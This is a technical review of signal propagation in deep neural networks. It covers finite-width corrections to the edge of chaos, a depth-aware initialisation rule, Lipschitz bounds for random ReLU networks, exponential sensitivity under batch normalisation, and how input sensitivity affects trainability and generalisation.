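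### Where the edge of chaos moves

A typical network preserves distances only if the drift is zero, which requires ln χ_1 = −a_1/N. Since a_1 is negative, χ_1 must be slightly above 1. The finite-width edge of chaos therefore lies at a larger weight variance than the infinite-width one.

The size of the shift also depends on how quickly ln χ_1 rises with the weight variance. The rise is slow for tanh because larger weights also enlarge the signal, which pushes more units onto the flat parts of the curve. At a bias variance of 0.05, ln χ_1 rises by about 0.21 per unit of σ_w². Dividing 1.68/N by this rate gives a shift of about 7.9/N, which moves the edge from σ_w² = 1.761 to 1.884 at width 64.

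The effect on gradients is large. At the infinite-width edge, the formula predicts that the squared length of a gradient 96 layers below the output of a width-64 network is typically

exp(−1.68 × 96/64) = exp(−2.52) ≈ 0.08

of its value at the output. Caesar measured a median of 0.076 in random networks. At the corrected weight variance the median was 0.83. A little decay remains because the formula for the shift is a first-order approximation. The gradient of a real training error, computed on MNIST images before any training, gave 0.076 and 0.81.

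The correction removes the drift but not the spread, because a corrected network still follows a random walk with steps of about the same size. At the infinite-width edge, the middle half of the networks ranged from 0.015 to 0.43, a factor of almost 30.

By this account, a width-64 tanh network initialized at the edge of chaos predicted for infinite width is in the ordered phase. S_l should therefore level off, but deep layers represent different inputs almost identically and little gradient reaches the early layers.

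Orthogonal weight matrices provide a test of this explanation. They preserve the length of vectors, so only the activation function can make the squared distance fluctuate. With these matrices, the theory predicts a_1 = −0.51 instead of −1.68 for tanh at the same bias variance, and no shift for a linear network. In simulations, the shift was about a quarter of its size with normally distributed weights. The measured drift was 13 to 18 per cent weaker than predicted, and Caesar has not explained the discrepancy.

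The expansion in 1/N fails in two situations:

- **Bias-free networks.** Just above σ_w² = 1, ln χ_1 rises only with the square of σ_w² − 1, so the weight variance has to move much further to offset the drift. The shift is then of order 1/√N instead of 1/N. The edge lies at about 1.31 for width 64 and 1.13 for width 256.
- **Slowly settling signals.** The calculation assumes that the signal size settles within far fewer than N layers. At width 16 and a settled signal size of 0.02 it does not, and the measured drift was −0.64/N where the formula gives −1.02/N.

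Even where the expansion works, it is only approximate in narrow networks. At width 64 and a bias variance of 0.05, the formula gives a shift of 0.12, while simulations give 0.14.

### Why calculations and simulations disagreed

Caesar recounts conflicting earlier results on whether finite width shifts the critical point. Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022) and Terin (2026) calculated that it does not at the order they considered, though both warned that this might not hold in general. Several simulations, however, placed the transition at a larger weight variance.

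The calculations average over all random networks, and rare networks in which distances grow dominate these averages. If the logarithm of the squared distance is roughly normal, the mean squared distance grows at a rate of (a_1 + b_1/2)/N per layer. For tanh at a bias variance of 0.05 this rate is +0.32/N, so the mean grows at the same weight variance at which the typical distance shrinks. The estimate is rough because it depends on the far tail of the distribution. The measured rates along the edge were mostly between +0.1/N and +0.8/N. Preserving the mean therefore requires a weight variance slightly below the infinite-width edge, and preserving the typical distance requires one above it.

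The calculations hid even this opposite shift because they expand the average in powers of depth divided by width. Over l layers, a growth rate of c/N multiplies the average by exp(cl/N), which is about 1 + cl/N when l is much smaller than N. With c = 0.32, a width of 64 and 10 layers, the correction to the average is 5 per cent. It looks like a displaced critical point only when the depth is comparable to the width, where the expansion no longer holds. The simulations followed individual networks, so they showed typical behaviour, which is what matters to anyone training one network.

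### An initialisation rule and its tests

The edge of chaos is a line, so a designer has to choose a point on it. A larger settled signal makes the network more nonlinear but also compresses input similarities into a narrower range. Caesar measured how much information the output similarity carried about the input similarity, using 128 pairs of inputs per network. This information stayed constant along the edge until the range of similarities had shrunk by a factor of about 2.7 over the network's full depth.

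The resulting rule, Crinit, uses the largest settled signal within this budget, which is 0.31 for 32 layers and 0.14 for 96. It sets the weight variance to the finite-width critical value for that signal, or uses the bias-free critical point if the bias variance would otherwise have to be negative. It also scales the first layer's weights so that the signal starts at its settled size. It replaces ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, and sets the slope according to the depth.

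Caesar trained networks of width 64 on MNIST for two passes through the data, without normalisation or skip connections. For each rule, Caesar used the best of three learning rates and trained 100 networks at each depth.

| Initialisation | Test accuracy, 32 layers | Test accuracy, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, σ_w² = 1 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| tanh, σ_w² = 2 | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| tanh, infinite-width edge at Crinit's chosen signal | 95.1% | 89.3% |
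| tanh, Crinit | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| tanh, orthogonal weights, σ_w² = 1 | 95.4% | 94.3% |
| tanh, orthogonal weights, Crinit | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| ReLU, He initialisation | 91.0% | 49.1% |
| Leaky ReLU, Crinit | 94.0% | 92.5% (79 of 100 networks; the rest diverged) |

Crinit clearly beats the standard rules at 96 layers, but little of the gain comes from the finite-width correction, since initializing at the infinite-width edge with the same signal size does almost as well. In a larger comparison of 1,000 pairs of 32-layer networks, the correction made no measurable difference to accuracy and cut the training steps needed to reach 85 per cent training accuracy by about 4 per cent. At width 32, where the correction is twice as large, it cut them by 11 per cent. Most of the improvement comes from choosing a suitable signal size and from the smaller first-layer weights, which take larger steps relative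 to their size.

The tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, were fairer to the standard rules. Caesar tuned the learning rate of every rule on separate validation images, and also ran versions of the standard rules with a tuned weight variance or leaky-ReLU slope. Crinit was more accurate than the standard rules at their usual settings in all twelve comparisons. Against the tuned versions, it was more accurate in eight and tied in four. For 96-layer tanh networks after ten passes through the data, accuracy was 77.0 per cent with the best usual setting, 84.0 per cent with a tuned weight variance and 86.0 per cent with Crinit.

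The search results give some support for the theory. For bias-free tanh networks, the search selected weight variances of 1.19 and 1.41, the grid values on either side of the predicted 1.31, rather than the infinite-width value of 1. When Caesar also gave these tuned networks Crinit's first layer, they matched Crinit within the error. The formula therefore removed the need for a search but did not improve on its result.

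### How much depth a given width allows

Near the edge of chaos, the infinite-width theory is reliable only when depth is much smaller than width. The table uses Caesar's values for tanh at a bias variance of 0.05. At infinite width, a perturbation's squared length would stay at 1 in every row. The spread is the factor by which the squared length commonly lies above or below its typical value (one standard deviation of its logarithm).

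| Depth ÷ width | Typical squared length, normal weights | Spread, normal weights | Typical squared length, orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | × 1.2 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | × 1.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | × 4.1 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.19 | × 7.4 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.006 | × 32 | 0.22 |

At a ratio of 0.01, the theory describes almost every network. At 0.1, it still describes the typical network fairly well, though individual networks differ noticeably. At 1, it is wrong about both typical and individual networks. Lesser and Chowdhury's networks had a ratio of 0.04 and Singh and Singh's had a ratio of 0.004, which helps explain why the theory fitted these earlier simulations so well.

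In Crinit's own tests on MNIST, no tanh network with normally distributed weights trained well at width 32 and 96 layers, a depth-to-width ratio of 3. Accuracy was 66 per cent with Crinit and 68 per cent with initialisation at the infinite-width edge of chaos. Leaky ReLU, which has no settled signal size to maintain, reached 89 per cent in the 78 of 100 networks that did not diverge.

Far from the edge of chaos, the infinite-width theory stays accurate for narrower networks. In the chaotic erf network without biases, ln χ_1 is about 0.204, and Caesar's formula gives a_1 of about −2.2. At width 64 the drift falls only to about 0.17 per layer. Over 50 layers, a perturbation in a typical network grows to about 70 times its original length at width 64 and about 154 times at width 1,000, compared with 162 times at infinite width.

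## How sensitive is a network to the worst perturbation?

The growth rates so far describe perturbations in random directions. The Lipschitz constant measures the most that the network can amplify a small perturbation, over all inputs and all directions.

In a network with many inputs, a small perturbation in the worst direction usually changes the output much more than one of the same length in a random direction. Suppose a network has d inputs and one output, and its gradient at some input is g. A small perturbation along g changes the output by |g| per unit of length, whereas one in a random direction changes it by |g|/√d (root mean square). For an image with 784 pixels, the worst direction changes the output 28 times as much as a random one. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest |g| over all inputs at which the gradient exists.

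The gradient norm at any input is a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses the largest gradient norm found at and near the data as its lower bound. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so researchers also need upper bounds.

### The product of spectral norms

The standard upper bound follows two inputs x and y through one layer:

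1. The biases cancel, so the pre-activations differ by W(x − y).
2. The length of W(x − y) is at most ‖W‖ · |x − y|. Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix W stretches any vector, which equals its largest singular value.
3. ReLU and tanh have slopes between 0 and 1, so the activation function cannot move two values further apart.

Each layer therefore stretches the distance by at most its spectral norm, and

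Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W_L‖ · … · ‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖.

Katende (2025) gives this short proof in *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics*, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) extends the bound to convolutional layers. The bound holds for any weights, random or trained.

For random weights the bound grows very fast. Zhou and Schoellig (2019), in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*, use a theorem about matrices with independent normal entries of standard deviation σ. If the matrix has N rows and n columns, its expected spectral norm is at most σ(√N + √n). A square layer with He initialisation has σ = √(2/N), which gives

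√(2/N) · 2√N = 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

Fifty such layers give a bound of 2.83⁵⁰, or about 3.8 × 10²², although the mean squared length of a random perturbation stays the same through all 50.

Almost all of this gap arises because the bound assumes that every layer stretches the same perturbation by its maximum factor, whereas in a random network the directions that successive layers stretch most are unrelated. A random-matrix calculation for very wide ReLU networks, which treats the slopes as independent of the weights, gives a much smaller stretch. If the input is as wide as the layers, the 50 layers together stretch the worst direction at a given input by a factor of only about 16.

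The bound also does not account for the units that ReLU switches off. With half of the units inactive, the worst stretch of one layer falls from 2.83 to 2.41, which still gives about 10¹⁹ over 50 layers. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the product arguably the most popular bound for large networks, because it is easy to compute, but warns that it can be far too pessimistic. The bound would also hold for activation functions with slopes down to −1, so it does not use the fact that the slopes of ReLU and tanh are never negative.

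Zhou and Schoellig took the exponential growth as a sign of expressive power. An upper bound cannot show that the Lipschitz constant itself grows, so they added a lower estimate, the spectral norm of the network with its activation functions removed. For deep ReLU networks, this estimate can exceed the true Lipschitz constant. For example, in a network with one unit per layer, the second hidden unit never becomes active if its weight and bias are both negative. The ReLU network then outputs a constant, while the linear version still has a non-zero slope.

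### Random ReLU networks

Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, proved bounds from both sides for untrained ReLU networks with d inputs, one output and L hidden layers of width N. They scaled the weights so that a random perturbation of length 1 changes the output by a mean square of 1 at any depth. The Lipschitz constant then gives the ratio of the worst response to the typical one. (With standard He initialisation, every bound shrinks by a factor of about √d, and so does the typical response.)

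With one hidden layer, the Lipschitz constant is proportional to √d, whatever the width and the biases. A small perturbation in the worst direction changes the output on the order of √d times as much as one in a random direction. Searching over all inputs for the most sensitive one increases this change by only a constant factor.

For deeper networks, the lower bound is still √d/4, provided that the width is at least a constant times dL² and the biases have symmetric distributions. The upper bound on the expected constant is

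C · (2√2)^L · √L · √(ln(eN/(d+1))) · √d,

where C is a fixed number. The two bounds therefore agree on the input dimension and nearly agree on the width. With 784 inputs, widening the layers from 1,000 to a million units raises the upper bound by a factor of only 2.6. But they disagree completely on depth, where the gap at 50 layers is a factor of more than 10²³. The exponential factor enters because the proof uses the product of spectral norms.

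Three of the same researchers have since closed most of the gap. In *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) show that without biases the constant is proportional to √(d · ln(eL)) in sufficiently wide networks. All bounds in the table omit constant factors.

| Random ReLU network | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound at L = 50, divided by √d |
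|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | √d | √d | – |
| L layers, symmetric biases, Geuchen and colleagues | √d | (2√2)^L · √L · √(ln(eN/(d+1))) · √d | 2.7 × 10²³ · √(ln(eN/(d+1))) |
| L layers, no biases, Dirksen and colleagues | √(d · ln(eL)) | √(d · ln(eL)) | 2.2 |
| L layers, biases from a fixed symmetric distribution such as the normal, Dirksen and colleagues | √(d · ln(eL)) | √d · (√L + √(ln N)) | 7.1 + √(ln N) |

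A rough count explains the logarithm. Two inputs at an angle θ activate partly different units in every layer, so after L layers the gradients at them have a correlation of only about (1 + θL/(3π))⁻³. In a 50-layer network, this is 1/8 at an angle of 11 degrees. The gradient therefore changes almost completely over angles of order 1/L, so the sphere of input directions contains roughly L^d patches with nearly unrelated gradients. The largest of n independent normal numbers grows like √(2 ln n), which for n = L^d is proportional to √(d · ln L).

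The theorem for networks without biases requires a width of at least a constant times dL⁶ ln(eL). For 784 inputs and 50 layers, this is about 6 × 10¹³ units before the constant is included, so the theorem describes a limit rather than any practical network. In narrower networks, random fluctuations between layers also affect the gradient.

Dirksen and colleagues also cover perturbations that change every pixel by a small, limited amount, which are the usual concern for images. For these, the constant is proportional to d instead of √d. If the gradient at some image has 784 independent standard normal entries, changing each pixel by 0.01 with random signs typically changes the output by 0.28, while matching the signs to the gradient changes it by about 6.3. The same would be true of a shallow network with such a gradient. In random ReLU networks, a chosen perturbation is dangerous mainly because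 there are many inputs, and hardly at all because of depth.

### An exponential worst case under batch normalisation

The product bound does not cover batch normalisation, because dividing a unit's value by its spread across the batch can enlarge differences without limit when the spread is small. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (November 2026) that the worst-case sensitivity can grow exponentially with depth even if no weight matrix stretches its input.

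The network processes k inputs at a time and has k units per layer, so a batch forms a k-by-k matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. Each layer multiplies this matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects, and then divides every column by its length. The activation functions are linear, and the basic version does not subtract the mean. For every depth m, some choice of orthogonal weights makes the distance between some pair of batches grow by a factor of at least C·exp(γm), where C and γ are positive constants.

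Two inputs and two units are enough to show the mechanism. After normalisation, each unit is a column of length 1, and only the angle between the two columns matters. In batch A the columns are identical, so the second unit adds no information and the matrix is rank-deficient. In batch B the columns are a millionth of a radian apart, so the matrix barely has full rank. The two batches are about 0.0000007 apart.

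If each layer rotates by 22.5 degrees, it mixes the two units. One new unit is mostly the sum of the old ones. The other contains more of their difference, and its column is shorter because the old columns nearly cancel in it. Normalisation stretches this column back to length 1, which magnifies the small difference. Each layer therefore multiplies the tangent of the angle between the two columns by exactly √2.

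| Layer | Angle between the columns, batch A | Angle between the columns, batch B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0.00006° |
| 20 | 0° | 0.06° |
| 40 | 0° | 46° |
| 50 | 0° | 88° |

Batch A stays rank-deficient, because neither a rotation nor a rescaling of columns can increase its rank. Batch B ends up with nearly perpendicular columns. The distance between a full-rank matrix and any rank-deficient one is at least the full-rank matrix's smallest singular value, so the two outputs are at least 0.98 apart. Fifty layers therefore magnify the distance between the batches by a factor of at least about 1.4 million.

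For general k, Soleymani and colleagues measure how evenly a batch spreads over its directions with the isotropy, which is the geometric mean of the eigenvalues of XᵀX divided by their arithmetic mean. The proof has three steps:

1. A random orthogonal matrix followed by normalisation raises the isotropy by a certain factor on average, so at least one matrix does no worse than this average. Choosing such a matrix at every layer makes the isotropy grow geometrically.
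2. The full-rank batch starts with an isotropy just large enough to approach 1 after m layers. Deeper networks therefore start from pairs that are exponentially closer together.
3. At the output, one batch is well spread and the other is still rank-deficient, so they are a fixed distance apart.

The proof guarantees growth of only about 5 per cent per layer for two units and a final isotropy of at least one half. This rate need not fall in wider networks, because the layers can leave any extra units unchanged.

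With exact normalisation, a single layer can magnify a distance by any factor, so the network has no finite Lipschitz constant. A 45-degree rotation gives one unit only the difference between the columns, and normalisation scales this difference to full length however small it was. The small constant that software adds to the variance, usually 0.00001, limits the magnification in one layer to about 316, so larger factors need depth.

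Soleymani and colleagues extend the theorem to normalisation with mean subtraction, and to ReLU. In the ReLU version, they set the trainable shift to 2, which makes every value positive, so ReLU changes nothing and the network is still linear between normalisations. They also add a linear classifier to the original network and show that an exponentially small perturbation can flip the classifier's decision. They use a similar construction to show that the output can be exponentially sensitive to the first layer's weights.

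### Random pairs barely separate

Soleymani and colleagues tested the two-unit case numerically. The proof does not give the weights, so at each layer they searched a grid of rotation angles for the one that raised the isotropy most. The specially constructed pairs separated exponentially with depth, and so did randomly rotated copies of them.

Soleymani and colleagues also sent pairs of random batches through the network, with the two batches in each pair differing by a small, normally distributed perturbation. For these pairs, the ratio of output distance to input distance barely changed with depth, both at the median and at the 95th percentile. They conclude that the explosion does occur in the worst case but is not typical of small perturbations.

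The 22.5-degree example explains the contrast. If two batches have columns 60 and 61 degrees apart, both angles approach 90 degrees, and after ten layers they differ by only 0.04 degrees. The same layers that separate a degenerate batch from its neighbour therefore bring two ordinary batches closer together. If the columns start at an angle θ, a small difference in the angle grows by a factor of at most 1/sin(2θ) at any depth. This limit is 1.2 for 60 degrees, 29 for 1 degree and 500,000 for a millionth of a radian.

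Near-degenerate batches are also rare among random ones. If the two columns point in independent random directions, they fall within a millionth of a radian of the same line in fewer than one batch in a million, so a test of randomly chosen pairs would almost never find the explosion. With normally distributed weights, even typical perturbations grow exponentially under batch normalisation, so the flat curves depend on the orthogonal weights.

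### Why this does not contradict the bounded gradients

Meterez and colleagues proved that gradients stay bounded at any depth in the same kind of network, with random orthogonal weights and linearly independent inputs. Both results hold, because the limit in their proof depends on the batch. They bound the expected logarithm of the gradient by

C · d⁵ · (gap³ + 1),

where d is the width and the isometry gap is minus the logarithm of the isotropy. The gap is 0.14 for columns 60 degrees apart and 13.8 for columns a millionth of a radian apart.

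For any one full-rank batch, the gap is fixed, so the gradient cannot grow forever. But the gap can be arbitrarily large, so no single limit covers all full-rank batches. Soleymani and colleagues choose a batch whose gap grows in proportion to the depth, which lets the limit grow with the cube of the depth. The new proof relies on the earlier theorem that random rotations raise the isotropy on average, which also explains why ordinary gradients stay bounded.

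Meterez and colleagues average over random weights, while Soleymani and colleagues pick weights that suit their pair of batches.

It is an open question whether real data come close to the dangerous case. Meterez and colleagues found that small batches of images almost always have full rank, but a full-rank batch can still have a large gap, as it does when two of its images are nearly identical.

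### Noise tests on images

Soleymani and colleagues propose that this mechanism helps to explain adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. They treat a greyscale image as a matrix of brightness values, which is a sum of simple patterns, each a column profile times a row profile, weighted by a singular value. In CIFAR-10 images, the first few of the 32 patterns carry most of the energy, so each image is close to a low-rank matrix. Independent noise on every pixel adds all the missing patterns, whereas noise on the singular values only changes the weights of the existing ones and so stays within the image's singular subspace.

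They tested a ResNet56, a 56-layer residual network with batch normalisation, already trained on CIFAR-10. They compared four types of noise, with equal energy before clipping pixel values to the valid range:

- **Singular-value noise** changes only the weights of the image's own patterns.
- **Pixel noise** changes every pixel independently.
- **Row noise and column noise** add random offsets along the rows or the columns.

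Singular-value noise reduced accuracy, confidence and classification margins much less than the other three. In one illustration with a smaller network, singular-value noise made a handwritten 5 look more like an 8 to a human, but the network still classified it correctly. Barely visible pixel noise caused the same network to misclassify its input.

The results show that the structure of the noise matters as well as its size, but they only weakly support the rank mechanism, mainly because of row and column noise. Each adds a single pattern to the image, and in the researchers' measurements it often left the effective rank unchanged or lowered it. Yet both types harmed the network far more than singular-value noise did. If the harm from new directions were proportional to how much they raised the rank, pixel noise should have been much more harmful than the other three types.

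The theorem also concerns the rank of a batch matrix with one row per input, while the tests change the rank of a single image. A batch of low-rank images can have full rank. Trained networks normally replace the batch statistics with fixed averages from the training data when they classify new images. The perturbation then has no influence on the scaling, so the theorem's mechanism cannot operate. Soleymani and colleagues do not state which mode their tests used. If the scaling was fixed, a simpler explanation would be that units that respond weakly to training images receive large scaling factors, and pixel noise may excite exactly those units.

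ResNet56 also has skip connections, which reduce the amplification inside each block and are absent from the theorem's networks. Labatie's formula for residual networks at initialisation gives a normalised sensitivity of about 4.6 for 27 two-layer blocks at the batch-normalised ReLU rate, compared with about 31,000 for 54 plain layers. These are averages, and the worst case in a residual network could still be large, but the theorem does not imply exponential growth there.

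Two comparisons isolate batch normalisation better than the ResNet56 test does. Soleymani and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing, with and without batch normalisation. The normalised networks often stayed accurate at low noise and then failed abruptly, while the others degraded more gradually. *Batch Normalization Is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway et al., 2019) had reported that batch normalisation lowered robustness to both noise and adversarial perturbations by double-digit percentages on five datasets. Both comparisons suggest that batch normalisation makes networks more fragile, but neither shows that rank is the reason. Soleymani and colleagues also cite *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (Zeise and Vlaar, 2025) in support, but that paper studies a separate question, how to optimise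 these layers during adversarial training.

The existing tests used random noise, so they do not measure the response to the worst perturbation. A direct test would train plain and residual networks of equal depth, measure the isometry gap of their batches, and check whether the gap predicts how easily a chosen perturbation changes the output.

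## Does high sensitivity harm learning, and does it persist after training?

Excessive sensitivity could prevent training from reducing a network's training error, or the network could train successfully but do badly on new examples. Most of the theory predicts the first failure, but the experiments better support the second.

### Why noise might stop training

Each training step averages the gradients of many examples and moves the weights against that average. This works because similar examples have similar gradients, so a step that helps one also helps the others. Suppose a batch holds 100 examples whose gradients have equal length. If every pair of gradients has a correlation of 0.5, the average step reduces each example's error by about half as much as a step using its own gradient alone would. If the gradients are uncorrelated, it reduces the error by a hundredth as much.

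Exploding sensitivity decorrelates the gradients of different inputs. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) calculated how the gradients of two inputs compare in a wide random network. In the bias-free erf network, whose χ_1 is 1.226, each layer of backpropagation multiplies the covariance of the two gradients by 0.914 and the squared length of each gradient by 1.226. After ten layers, the correlation between the gradients is about 5 per cent of its value at the output.

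Labatie's argument that noisy gradients make training take random steps depends on fresh noise in the inputs, but ordinary training uses the same images on every pass. Their accidental details stay fixed, so a network could in principle memorise them one example at a time.

### The depth that training can reach

As the correlation between two inputs nears its final value (1 in the ordered phase, c* in the chaotic phase), each layer shrinks the remaining gap by a constant factor. Schoenholz and colleagues define the depth scale ξ_c as the number of layers over which the gap shrinks by a factor of 2.7:

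ξ_c = −1 / ln( σ_w² E[φ′(u) φ′(u′)] ),

where u and u′ are normal with variance q* and the final correlation. In the ordered phase u and u′ coincide, and the expression inside the logarithm is χ_1. On the edge of chaos ξ_c is infinite. Far beyond ξ_c, the deep layers no longer reflect which inputs were alike.

Schoenholz and colleagues tested whether this limits training. They trained tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a bias variance of 0.05 and weight variances from 1 to 4. Networks trained if they were no deeper than about 6ξ_c. This boundary hardly depended on the dataset, the length of training or the optimiser. At a depth of 6ξ_c, the gap has shrunk about 400-fold. Schoenholz and colleagues had no explanation for the factor of six.

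The table applies their rule to the erf network with a signal size of 1.

| Bias variance | χ_1 | ξ_c, in layers | Trainable depth, 6ξ_c | Change in a perturbation's length over that depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.226 | 11 | 66 | × 800 |
| 0.1 | 1.103 | 13 | 76 | × 40 |
| 0.17 | 1.017 | 60 | 360 | × 23 |
| 0.184 | 1.000 | Infinite | No limit | × 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.981 | 51 | 310 | × 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.613 | 2 | 12 | × 0.05 |

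The limit is much stricter deep in the ordered phase than deep in the chaotic phase, and it doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of perturbation growth. Under this rule, one network can be trained with up to 800-fold growth, but another with only up to 23-fold growth.

Near the edge of chaos, gradients keep a steady size and correlations survive to great depth, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters. Dropout separates them by setting a random selection of units to zero at every training step, so two passes of the same image use different masks and drift apart. In a network without biases, dropping 1 per cent of the units lowers the correlation of two identical inputs from 1 to 0.99 in a single layer. Perfect correlation is then no longer stable, so there is no edge of chaos and ξ_c, the depth scale over which correlations survive, is finite everywhere. Gradients still keep a steady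 size at a suitable weight variance, because a single mask only rescales the weights slightly.

At that variance, even 1 per cent dropout limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, although much deeper networks should have trained if gradient size set the limit. ξ_c predicted the boundary well for dropout of 1, 2 and 6 per cent. This is causal evidence that losing the similarity between inputs harms training even when the gradients have a healthy size, though dropout adds noise at every layer and does not only amplify existing differences.

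Later work qualified the advice to start at the edge of chaos. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) compared tanh networks along the edge and found that training becomes less efficient once the activation function saturates, which fits Caesar's finding that signal size matters. Philipp and Carbonell's more basic objection is that the depth scale describes an infinitely deep network, and that a plain ReLU network with He initialisation lies on the edge of chaos yet still fails at great depth.

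### Harm that comes from scale alone

Bias-free ReLU networks can isolate the effect of raw scale, because their weight variance does not affect S_l. Dadoun and colleagues found that, in such networks with a width of 256, the largest stretch of the Jacobian at initialisation grew slowly with depth at σ_w² = 2, exploded at 4 and vanished at 0.5. They trained networks at three weight variances on MNIST for 70 epochs. With σ_w² = 2, training worked at depths of up to 100 layers, and they conclude that a stable Jacobian is necessary for useful accuracy.

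S_l therefore cannot be the reason that the other variances failed. The cause is the raw scale, and a simple rescaling removes it:

1. Multiply each of the L weight matrices by c and divide the network's output by c^L. The network computes the same function as before.
2. Each weight is now c times larger, and its gradient is c times smaller.
3. A step size c² times larger therefore changes every weight by the same proportion as before, and plain gradient descent passes through the same sequence of functions.

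For σ_w² = 4, c is √2, and the fix is to divide the output by 2^(L/2), which is about 10¹⁵ for 100 layers, and double the step size. For σ_w² = 0.5, c is 1/2, and the fix for 100 layers is to multiply the output by about 10³⁰ and divide the step size by four. Dadoun and colleagues chose the learning rate from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1 but did not change the scale of the output. Their result therefore shows that a badly scaled network fails under a standard training recipe, but not that learning requires a stable Jacobian.

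Their pruning experiments confirm that the scale of the weights alone can harm training. Removing a random share s of the weights multiplies the squared length of a perturbation by 1 − s at each layer, and dividing the surviving weights by √(1 − s) restores it. On Fashion-MNIST, this correction made pruned networks of the same width much easier to train. It multiplies all the weights by one constant, so it changes only their scale and leaves S_l the same. The correction no longer stabilised the Jacobian when 99 per cent of the weights were removed, leaving each unit with two or three inputs.

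A stable Jacobian is not sufficient for good learning either. Caesar's narrower 96-layer ReLU networks, which also used He initialisation, did poorly after two passes through MNIST. Width and training time matter too.

### Networks that train but do not generalise

Philipp and Carbonell searched much harder for a learning rate that works. They drew 750 fully connected architectures at random, 250 for each of three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small set of noisy wave measurements. The architectures differed in depth, activation function, initial weights, normalisation and skip connections, but each had about a million parameters. They trained each one with 40 learning rates. They used 64-bit arithmetic, which carries about 16 significant digits instead of 7.

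For the wave measurements, Philipp and Carbonell also trained the networks only to minimise training error. Several architectures with a very high nonlinearity coefficient (a measure close to S_l that uses perturbations with the shape of the data) reached zero or nearly zero training error, though one needed a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. This contradicts the claim that highly sensitive networks cannot be trained. Philipp and Carbonell attribute the difference to their wide search of learning rates and their numerical precision.

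Philipp later added another condition: the network must not use batch normalisation or data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). Both change what the network receives for the same image from one pass to the next. This agrees with the argument about noise, since a network can memorise accidental details only if they stay fixed. None of Philipp's convolutional architectures with a high coefficient trained, and all of them used batch normalisation or data augmentation.

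Success on the training data did not carry over to new examples. The networks with the best test error had coefficients between about 1 and 3 before training, and test error rose as the coefficient moved away from this range. Philipp's 2021 study, which added 552 convolutional architectures, recommends a range of 1 to 5. Its fully connected networks did no better than guessing when the coefficient was above about 100,000, with one exception. The results changed little when Philipp used Adam to train the networks on the wave measurements.

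The size of the coefficient may explain this. Philipp's rule of thumb is that a random perturbation of relative size 1 divided by the coefficient is enough to corrupt the output. With a coefficient of 1,000, randomly changing every pixel by about 0.1 per cent would be enough. New images differ from the training images by far more than this, so what the network learned about one image does not carry over to similar images. Philipp and Carbonell found that tiny random perturbations to the test data raised the error of most high-coefficient networks.

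Generalisation seems to fail at much smaller depths than training does. In a wide batch-normalised network, the overall coefficient is roughly the product of the layers' coefficients, and it passes 5 after about 8 layers of ReLU, 20 of tanh, 47 of SELU or 95 of the sigmoid. Yang and colleagues could train such ReLU networks at up to about 50 layers. Philipp saw no benefit from more than about 10 layers in the fully connected networks.

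### What the correlations cannot show

Across these architectures, the correlation between the logarithm of the initial coefficient and the test error was between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the dataset. Philipp warns against reading much into these figures, because they depend on how the architectures were chosen. If every sampled network had the same coefficient, for example, the correlation would be zero.

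Deeper networks tend to have a higher coefficient, and skip connections lower it. But even at the same coefficient, networks with skip connections had lower test error than others, so part of their advantage has another source. Networks whose outputs barely varied between inputs did badly even when their coefficient was low.

In a smaller experiment that varied fewer things at once, Philipp and Carbonell made plain ReLU networks deeper while He initialisation kept the size of the gradient steady. The coefficient and the test error both rose with depth, which the gradient's size could not have predicted. This is better evidence that sensitivity relative to the signal harms learning, though depth also changes other things, including how much the outputs vary between inputs.

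Philipp also got networks whose outputs hardly varied to train and generalise, even with extreme vanishing gradients, by subtracting the constant part of the output and using a modified form of gradient descent. For excessively nonlinear networks, the fix was nonlinearity normalisation, which adjusts the activation functions until the coefficient reaches a chosen value. This greatly reduced the test error of poor architectures. Intervening on nonlinearity gives stronger evidence than a correlation, but the method also centres and rescales each layer's values, so the lower error may not be due to reduced nonlinearity alone.

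### Why too little sensitivity also hurts

A network with a coefficient of 1 is essentially linear and cannot fit complex data. Philipp and Carbonell's measurements were too noisy to show this effect, but Philipp's convolutional study found it. The study blended each of 12 activation functions with a straight line, in steps from no blending to a fully linear function, and kept most other features of the architecture fixed within each family. Many of the nearly linear networks could not reach zero training error on CIFAR-10, and some stayed close to 60 per cent, about the same as logistic regression, which is purely linear.

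The right amount of nonlinearity also depends on the data. Philipp showed this by altering the wave measurements, which have 40 inputs and three classes. Philipp drew two random vectors, assigned each example to one of them, and replaced the example with a weighted average of itself and its assigned vector, keeping the label. With a weight of 0.99 on the random vector, examples that share a vector lie 100 times closer together than before, while the distance between the two groups keeps the overall spread large. A network then has to react about 100 times more strongly to a small change in its input to separate the classes.

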